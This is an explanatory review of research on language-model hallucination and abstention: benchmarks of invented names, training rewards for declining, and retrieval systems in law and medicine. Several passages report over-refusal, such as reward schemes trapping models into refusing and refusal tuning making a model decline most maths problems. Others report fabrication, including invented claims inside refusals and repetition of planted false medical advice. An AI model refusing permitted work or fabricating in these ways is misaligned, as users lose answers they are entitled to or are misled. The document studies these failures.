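The way a user asks a question also affects whether a model declines. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on names that refer to nothing. It made 62,411 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search found matches for 4.6% of a sample, so a few names may be real, but excluding the matches did not change the findings.

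Models often recognised that a name was not real when the question raised that possibility, but did much worse when the question assumed the name was real. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6% of the invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, but supplied a meaning for 42% when asked what they meant. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied a meaning for 33%. A lawyer who misremembers the name of a doctrine and asks what it means is asking the same kind of question but, unlike the testers, does not know the name is wrong.

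Neither larger size nor specialisation reliably reduced fabrication. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the terms, compared with 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, failed to decline 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for a general model from the Mistral family. Of two medical models, one did much better than its general counterpart and the other did worse.

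How often a model declines questions about invented names also indicates how often it will decline questions about real but obscure ones. Across combinations of models and question types, these two abstention rates correlated strongly (0.78), while the rates for invented and common names correlated only weakly (0.31). Some of the models that declined questions about invented names most often also declined more questions about common subjects, so part of their success came from general caution.

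Even a refusal can contain fabrication. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims in 11 of them. Asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the incident was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. A program that treats every response containing "I'm not aware of" as safe would have passed this one on to the user.

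### Declining half the questions

Refusing whole questions does not remove errors from the longer answers a model still gives. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words on people, businesses, paintings and other subjects picked at random from the public database Wikidata. Each overview had to include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children.

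A program first compared each overview with a description of the subject. It then checked the three facts in the overviews that matched.

| Model | Questions declined | Overviews that did not match the subject | Requested facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |

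GPT-5-mini declined half of the questions, but the overviews it did write had about as many wrong or missing facts as those of GPT-4.1, which almost never declined. GPT-5-mini's refusals may still have helped, because it might have done much worse on the questions it declined. The last column overstates fabrication because it includes facts that the model left out. The program also agreed with human judges on only 88% of facts.

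Robertson and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models usually recognise a subject but may lack details about it. A model can be right to attempt an overview of a minor painter and still invent the painter's birthplace. In long answers, it therefore makes more sense to apply the threshold to each claim, so the model gives the rest of the overview and either omits the birthplace or says it does not know it.

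### How many right answers does a lower error rate cost?

Letting a model decline to answer turns some wrong answers into refusals without adding to what the model knows. It also turns some right answers into refusals, though fewer when the model declines based on a better signal of whether its answer is correct. Moon measured this loss with a program outside the model. The program asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability of being correct, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold.

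When the models had to answer everything, they got about 47% of the questions right. A perfect signal would have released all of those answers and none of the wrong ones. The actual results, averaged over the 12 small models, were much worse:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective error | Share of the right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% | about 70% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% | about 30% |
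| 90% | 4% | 11% | about 8% |

Reducing selective error from 29% to 11% meant withholding about nine in ten of the correct answers the program released at the lowest threshold. The conversion to probabilities also has to suit the questions users ask. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by declining every question.

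A stricter agreement threshold won't catch errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model always gives the same right answer to 50 out of 100 questions, always gives the same wrong answer to 5, and varies its answers to the other 45. A system that checks only agreement can decline those 45, but it cannot tell the 5 from the 50. Its selective error, the share of answered questions it gets wrong, will then be 5 out of 55, or about 9%, and a stricter threshold cannot lower it without declining everything. A system that uses a different signal might catch some of the five.

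The floor for calibrated base models does not apply to a system that can decline, so with a given model and signal, the deployer can lower the error rate by having the system answer fewer questions. Choosing between models can involve the same tradeoff. On Artificial Analysis' closed-book questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 9 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but also about 17 points fewer incorrectly. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A better model or signal can lower the error rate with less loss of coverage.

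## Can further training remove fabrication?

Declining to answer works better when the model has learned when to decline, and only a developer can train it to do that. Post-training might reduce fabrication by adding missing facts, teaching the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, or rewarding true answers and penalizing false ones.

### Adding the missing facts

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune a model on facts it lacks, as a hospital might do with its own drug protocols. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects facts the model already has. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question in a large set 170 times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts,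 and tested the resulting models on other questions.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the models had learned everything, and the more unknown facts a set contained, the worse its model did on the test. Across all the runs,

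accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

where each share is the fraction of the training set that consists of known or unknown facts the model has learned. In the extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 96% to 56% on questions that the base model had reliably answered. The harm also spread to types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, at a little over a third of the strength.

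Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this effect in newer open models and found ways to prevent most of it. When they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell from 93% to 78%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, it learned almost as many new facts and its accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points. Updating only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method would suit a developer who wants to change only the format of the answers.

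When learning new facts makes a model less accurate about facts it already knew, the cause seems to be interference between similar facts rather than a lack of capacity. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real cities. Teaching a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage to existing knowledge.

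Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the overall share of new facts in training affects hallucination less than whether a whole type of fact is new. They used invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university. When every training example of one type was new to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. Including a few known examples of the same type reduced this loss, as did adding a small number of known facts near the end of training. Dang and colleagues think the errors spread through similar wording, while Kaplan and colleagues emphasise overlap in how the model represents names.

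All three papers study forgetting, meaning wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer. Gekhman and colleagues' warning still applies to ordinary fine-tuning, but it is no longer a reason to rule out adding facts by fine-tuning. A developer who adds facts this way should retest the model on the old facts as well as test it on the new ones.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

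Refusal tuning keeps facts the model doesn't know in the training data but replaces their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a set in which half the facts were unknown. With the original answers, the model answered every test question and got at most 43% right. With the replacements, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. The replacements also prevented the drop in answer accuracy that longer training had caused.

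Long answers need a finer method, because one example answer may mix claims the base model can recall with claims it cannot. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked the base model five questions about each claim in about 3,500 example answers. If the base model did not recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the answer without it, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained. This removed about 12% of the claims.

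Becker and colleagues asked a Qwen model with four billion parameters for biographies of 500 people. It refused 4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 252 after fine-tuning on the rewritten examples. The share of its claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% to 56%. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from about 5,100 to 2,600. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the new model as more conservative rather than better at producing facts. The ordinary model had fabricated claims about nearly all the people the new model refused to write about, though on a second test the new model also refused some well-known subjects.

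### A reward with three outcomes

Refusal tuning fixes the list of unanswerable questions before training starts, even though the model changes during training. Reinforcement learning can instead judge the answers that the model currently gives. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Each training step works as follows:

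1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. A second model compares them with the correct answer and assigns the rewards.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one refusal. The average reward is −0.75, so the refusal is above average and becomes more likely. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one refusal, the average is +0.25, so the refusal becomes less likely. In general, the model learns to decline a question when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

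Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a refusal the same reward as a wrong answer. All four responses in the first group then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them, while training on the second group penalises the refusal. Because training sometimes penalises refusals and never favours them over wrong answers, the model eventually stops refusing.

Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over four sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

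| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32% | 53% | 85% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Refusal tuning | 20% | 33% | 53% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, refusals count as wrong | 37% | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 31% | 21% | 52% | 40% |

Refusal tuning and the three-outcome reward both led the model to answer about half the questions. After refusal tuning, the model withheld right answers about as readily as wrong ones, so its selective error did not improve. The three-outcome reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. On a Qwen model, refusal tuning did better, cutting selective error from 73% to 53%, but the three-outcome reward cut it to 41%.

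These are small models, and a selective error of 40% is far too high for a clinic. A developer can make the model more cautious by changing the rewards. Wei and colleagues tested a reward of 0.5 for declining, which raises the threshold for answering to 75%. On one set of questions, with documents for the model to consult, wrong answers fell from 19% to 16% and right answers from 57% to 51%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for declining controls this trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced accuracy less in larger models.

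Training of this kind can also make a model refuse too often. According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed three-outcome reward can push a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the model learns to refuse before it has found the right answers. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

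Some newer schemes therefore vary the reward by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies one to models that search for information. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and declining scores roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance would score 0.7 for declining and an average of 0.3 for answering. The scheme also lowers the reward for declining if the model declines too often and raises it if the model declines too rarely. Before that adjustment, the break-even point is again a 50% chance of being right, so a high-stakes system would need different reward values.

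### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that only learns to answer or decline has one threshold built into it. A hospital might want a stricter threshold for doses than for visiting hours, which requires a reliable estimate of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and set

reward = c − (q − c)²

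where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 0.6, the average is 0.36, the highest it can get with that answer. For a model that reports its true chance p, the average reward is p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other standard penalties lack this property. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a model may do better under it by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

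Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62%, compared with 63%).

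### Training that makes abstention worse

Damani and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the average gap rose from 40 points for the base model to 46 after right-or-wrong training. They cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration.

Training for step-by-step reasoning can also make models less willing to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give. She leaves out the dog's weight, which a reliable model would ask for.

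Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. When the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. They often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the ordinary models' answers, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found cases where reasoning models did not abstain although their internal signals showed that the problem was unsolvable.

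In a series of Llama-based models released after each stage of training, fine-tuning on examples and then on human preferences improved abstention on most types of question. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reversed some of the gain. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning on examples. Some models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

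The problem persisted in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of open models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one, and found that the reasoning versions were generally worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. The reasoning versions also wrote long chains of reasoning about questions they should have declined. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on images paired with instructions for a robot, some of which referred to missing or ambiguous objects. The model abstained less often as the testers allowed it more reasoning effort. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those still have the problem.

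Training a model to reason does not always make it guess. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before they answer, but GPT-5-mini declined far more of the SimpleQA questions. The rewards used in training are a more likely cause of guessing than reasoning itself. A model that declines to guess a stranger's birthday may still invent a patient's missing weight, so a clinic should test both kinds of question.

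### What changes and what stays missing

These results fit Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which sets a minimum fabrication rate only for calibrated models. Post-training can move probability from invented birthdays to "I don't know", even though obituaries rarely contain those words. The model then fabricates less but matches its training text less well, which is why Kalai and colleagues write in the Nature paper that models that do not hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated".

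Calibration in the theorem means agreement with the training text, whereas Damani and colleagues compare the confidence a model states with how often it is right. A model can answer "I don't know" far more often than its training text does and still state its confidence accurately, so the theorem does not conflict with their goal.

Training a model to refuse instead of guessing does not teach it new facts. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama from memory, the three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by about 33 percentage points and raised refusals by about 34. Training can also bring out facts that a model holds only weakly. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning on facts that the base model recalled only some of the time. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share of right answers from 32% to 37%. But no choice of rewards can teach a model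 a birthday that appears in neither its pretraining data nor its fine-tuning data.

### Abstention on new subjects

Hospitals and law firms will often ask questions unlike those the developer used in training. Wei and colleagues trained on only one of their four sets of questions, and wrong answers fell on all four. However, selective error, the share of given answers that were wrong, varied between sets. When Llama answered from memory, it was 30% on the training set, 36% and 41% on two others, and 66% on the hardest, which requires several steps of recall. A model that followed the 50% threshold accurately would have stayed below 50% on every set.

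Refusal tuning transferred much worse than the three-outcome reward. Llama originally solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems. After refusal tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% of them and solved only 2%. After training with the three-outcome reward, it declined 3% and solved 85%.

Stated confidence also becomes less reliable on new subjects. Damani and colleagues' method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3 points on the type of question used in training, but the gap was 21 points on the six other question sets. That is about half the base model's gap but still too large for a rule such as "release only answers with at least 95% confidence". A deployer would have to reset the threshold using questions from its own work whose answers it already knows.

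## Does giving the model documents to consult solve the problem?

Retrieval fetches documents for the model to answer from, which can supply facts the model lacks and let it answer questions it would otherwise have to decline to avoid an error. It removes nearly all errors on short factual questions. It helps much less with long answers in law and medicine, where models often cite real documents that do not support their claims.

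### From question to citation

Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's system whether a patient on a blood thinner can also take a certain antibiotic. In advance, software has split the hospital's documents into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A basic system then takes six steps:

1. It converts the pharmacist's question into an embedding, which serves as the query.
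2. It searches the collection for passages with similar embeddings.
3. It ranks these passages by similarity and keeps the best few.
4. It puts them into the model's prompt, together with the question.
5. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer.
6. The model cites the passages that it presents as support.

A passage can resemble the question without answering it. A page about the antibiotic's side effects might rank above the table of drug interactions that the pharmacist needs. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that a basic system searches only once, before the model starts reasoning, so the model cannot retrieve a missing passage. Supplying many more passages does not fully solve this, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

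Newer "agentic" systems let the model decide when to search, reword the query and search again. This helps with questions that require several documents, since the first document may reveal what to look for next. But a mistake in an early step can misdirect the later searches.

### What takes the place of the floor

The floor on fabrication in base models comes from facts that the training data rarely or never mention. With retrieval, the model doesn't need to have memorised these facts. It can answer a question about a stranger's birthday from a single obituary, if the search finds it.

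Kalai and Vempala's theorem sets no such minimum rate for errors in reading a supplied source, and they note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed a larger reduction in these errors than in errors from memory. A model may still misread its sources.

A system with retrieval can still go wrong because the collection lacks the fact, the search misses it or the model misreads it. As a share of all questions,

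error ≈ P(not found) × P(answers anyway and is wrong) + P(found) × P(misread)

Here "found" means that the passages in the prompt contain the answer, and "misread" covers every wrong answer the model gives despite having it. The second and fourth probabilities apply only to the questions in their own group. The following numbers are invented to show how the parts interact:

| | Not found | Wrong answer when not found | Misread when found | Total error |
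|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.7% |
| Better search | 5% | 50% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Better reading | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| More refusals when the answer is missing | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3.7% |

In this example, teaching the model to decline when the passages lack an answer helps more than halving failed searches. The order would change with other starting values, so a deployer has to measure the parts separately. Better search also cannot find a document that is not in the collection.

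### When the answer is not in the documents

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured something close to these terms. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for this method.) They tested three commercial systems on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. They had collected one web document for each question, and all three systems searched the same 1,000 documents. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions to see whether the systems would decline to answer.

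All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. To limit the effect of this conflict, they hid the systems' names from the three models that graded the answers, and they published their logs. Their product did not come first in their main ranking. The OpenAI and Gemini systems received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's did not.

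Without documents, GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to about 55% of the questions. OpenAI's retrieval system, which uses the same model, gave wrong answers to about 2%.

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Wrong, all questions | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Declined, all questions | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Answered, the 18 questions without an answer in the documents | 22% | 98% | 17% |
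| Answered wrongly, the same 18 questions | 11% | 37% | 6% |

Gemini's overall error rate is 1.8% × 37% + 98.2% × 2.4%, or about 3.0%. The second term covers every question whose answer was in the collection, so it includes errors from failed searches as well as from misreading. Most of Gemini's errors came from these questions, because the collection lacked answers to only 1.8% of the questions.

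Real collections are rarely so complete. If 20% of questions had no answer in the documents and the other rates stayed the same, Gemini's total error rate would rise to about 9% and OpenAI's to about 4%. The low overall error rates in the table therefore hide a difference that could matter a great deal with other collections.

Gemini's results also benefited from the questions being about public facts, which it could recall from training. It answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the documents did not contain the answer, and 33 of those answers were correct. A hospital's internal protocols or a client's contracts were probably never in the training data, so a system that behaved the same way there would fabricate nearly every time. Do Rosario and colleagues also expect this, but they did not test private documents. Their 18 questions of this kind are enough to show that Gemini behaved differently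 from the other two systems, but too few to show which of those two is better.

CustomGPT.ai's system was cautious mainly because it usually declined to answer when its search returned nothing to cite. Such empty searches account for 89% of its refusals on answerable questions. This caution left it with about 8 percentage points fewer correct answers than OpenAI's system.

A deployer could instead use a measure of the model's uncertainty to catch unsupported answers, but *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) found that this works only if the search retrieves relevant passages. The study used perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer are under the model, given the question and the retrieved passages. It tested four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

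In the first test, the unsupported answers contained a deliberate error, such as a changed name, date or number. A randomly chosen unsupported answer looked more suspicious by perplexity than a randomly chosen supported one 81% to 91% of the time. Ansari and Agrahari then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let them write their own answers. For two combinations of model and question set, the figure dropped to 29% and 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the unsupported answers now usually looked more certain than the supported ones.

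This reversal may occur because the model completes the answer from memory when the passage lacks the decisive fact, and it can assign that answer a high probability. Adding a second passage raised both figures to about 75%. The 20% figure is imprecise because it depends on only seven supported answers, but its confidence interval lies below 50%. On 875 answers that people had labelled, perplexity did only slightly better than guessing, at 58%. A threshold that works when the search finds the decisive fact may therefore fail on questions where the search misses it.

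### Passages that do not settle the question

A model has a clear reason to decline when a search returns nothing. It is harder for the model to recognise when a passage is on the right subject but does not answer the question. In Do Rosario and colleagues' study, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to answerable questions cited sources, and all of Gemini's had passages attached. In a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures during pilot runs, the system declined or answered incorrectly even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

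Legal research has many such traps, because courts overrule earlier decisions and similar phrases can have unrelated meanings. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial tools that combine a language model with a legal database. Some providers had advertised their legal citations as free of hallucinations. The researchers wrote over 200 queries, registered them in advance and reviewed the responses by hand. They counted a response as an error if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

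LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and made errors on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and made errors on 33%. If the remaining responses count as refusals, the selective error (the share of answers that contained errors) was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. A third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, refused or gave answers without proper support on more than 60% of the queries, according to the published version of the study (2025). All three made fewer errors than GPT-4 without a legal database.

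Answer length was one reason for the gap between Lexis and Westlaw (LawNext, 2024). Westlaw's answers were longer, and a longer answer contains more statements that can be wrong.

Some of the errors come directly from the way retrieval works. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* recounts two of the study's examples. In one, Lexis+ AI found the decisive document but misread it, presenting a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as current law while citing the case that had overruled it. In the other, it found and relied on the wrong document. The question was about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, but the source was about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning.

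Another of the tools' answers cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The claim it attributed to that paragraph was probably also false, because it conflicted with a Supreme Court decision on a related rule.

LLRX points out that the researchers last updated the study behind these rates in May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel in August 2025. Independent evidence about the newer products is scarce. According to Vaquill, a competitor, Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, and Lexis withdrew from it. The old rates may no longer apply, but buyers have little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

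### Real sources, unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reuses many of the legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' study to test general-purpose models. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions from the user, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim.

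A program then takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDF files. It checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the program instead looks for invented software packages and functions, and calculates the share of responses that contain any.

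The table gives the rates without and with web search for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% → 33% | 34% → 36% |
| Research papers | 84% → 30% | 75% → 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% → 29% | 74% → 49% |
| Programming | 26% → 29% | 32% → 16% |
| Average | 60% → 30% | 54% → 38% |

Web search greatly reduced fabrication by GPT-5.2 and Claude on research papers and medical guidelines, but fabrication rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming.

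These results don't necessarily contradict the error rate of about 2% for OpenAI's retrieval system, because the tasks are very different. A short factual question has one answer, which often appears in a single sentence on a web page. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search had already reached 95% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. Their own benchmark requires detailed explanations in which every claim needs support, and some details appear only deep inside a long document.

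On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. (A claim can fail both checks.)

| | Source does not exist or is wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6% | 52% |

Search almost eliminated invented references, which fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that looking references up would prevent many of these errors. It did less to make the claims match the sources. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may therefore describe the details of a paper after reading only its title and summary. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which tended to cite research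 papers, and this may explain part of the difference between them.

Models also repeated earlier mistakes, with between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappearing later in the conversation. Outside programming, error rates rose as conversations went on, probably because the model treated its earlier errors as fact. Running a new search for each question does not remove these errors from the conversation.

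The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* described the 30% average as how often the best system gave incorrect information. That overstates the result, because Fan and colleagues measured whether the cited source supported each claim, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Their rates are therefore not fabrication rates. Their program agreed with human judges on only 88% of decisions about support, although two humans agreed with each other on just 93%. Both tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

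A claim that the source doesn't support is a problem for a lawyer or doctor even if it is true, because somebody has to find another source for it or leave it out.

### Patients' questions and patients' records

Search can also make an answer less complete. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 282 real questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer specialists in training wrote the 3,130 scoring criteria. The best models covered about 80% of what the trainees wanted to see.

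The share of responses with at least one factual error ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama, for example, described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, which is the definition of stage IV. Doctors generally consider stage IV incurable, but some stage III patients can still have treatment that aims at a cure. The automatic check that produced these rates had a false-alarm rate of 5.8% in validation, so the lowest figures may consist largely of false alarms.

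Zhao and colleagues then switched on web search for questions whose scoring criteria asked for references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 66.8 to 63.9 and GPT-5's from 73.8 to 72.8. Neither drop was statistically significant, so search had no clear effect on completeness. In one case, a model explained the phases of clinical trials correctly without search but left them out with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that retrieved material can lead a model to leave out what it already knows.

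Claude Sonnet 4.5's links supported the accompanying claims 96% of the time. But a link to a general health website can support a claim without being the evidence a doctor would want. When a criterion required a particular kind of source, such as a peer-reviewed study, Claude met it only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

The 96% is far above the support rates in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, but the two studies used different questions and units of measurement. Zhao and colleagues checked each link the model provided, whereas Fan and colleagues checked detailed claims for which the model had to provide a source. A model can do well on Zhao and colleagues' measure by citing sources only for its safest statements.

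Patient records should be an easier case, because the relevant documents are all about one person and the hospital already holds them. But a long record may not fit into the prompt. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier tool at UC San Diego from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, so the tool summarised only a selection of notes.

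A newer Epic tool, IP Insights, also uses few of the notes available to it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and others that evaluated the tool across seven hospitals. On average, its 706 summaries drew on 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 statements, and an automatic detector flagged 11.8% of the statements as hallucinations. When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time.

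Yesil Science, a health-AI company, concludes that nearly one in eight clinical facts was fabricated. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because the detector's flags are not confirmed errors. The detector agreed with doctors on 97% of statements, but that check covered only five summaries. The true rate could be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if they were all missed fabrications. The 5.8% figure alone also does not show that the tool missed anything important, because notes in a hospital record often repeat one another. Even a 9% fabrication rate is too high for a summary that a doctor might use without checking.

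A Stanford pilot with a different design had more encouraging results. According to TechTarget, 11 hospital doctors spent ten weeks using a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night it drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and the doctors could use or ignore them. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that made-up content was rare (2%) and there were no citation errors. Factual mistakes (20%) and missing information (25%) were much more common. These percentages are probably not comparable with the 11.8% for Epic's tool, which is a percentage of individual statements.

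The reasons for the missing information fit the error sum. Some events happened after the system had written its draft, and some laboratory results were stored outside the notes it could read. A better language model would not have found these facts, because they were not in the collection. In other cases, the model had the information but did not identify it as important.

A document can also be wrong, which the error sum leaves out. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. They tested nine models with over a million prompts, HIT Consultant reports. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is unsafe, and several models repeated the advice. Checking their answers against the note would reveal no error, because the models had reproduced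 it accurately. Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, recommends in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that hospitals use the altered notes to measure how often a system passes on a falsehood.

### Do citations make errors easier or harder to catch?

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that retrieval can reduce fabrication and still increase misplaced confidence. They call it "legitimacy laundering" when retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not justify. Their article contains no new measurements, but Fan and colleagues' data provide some support for the argument.

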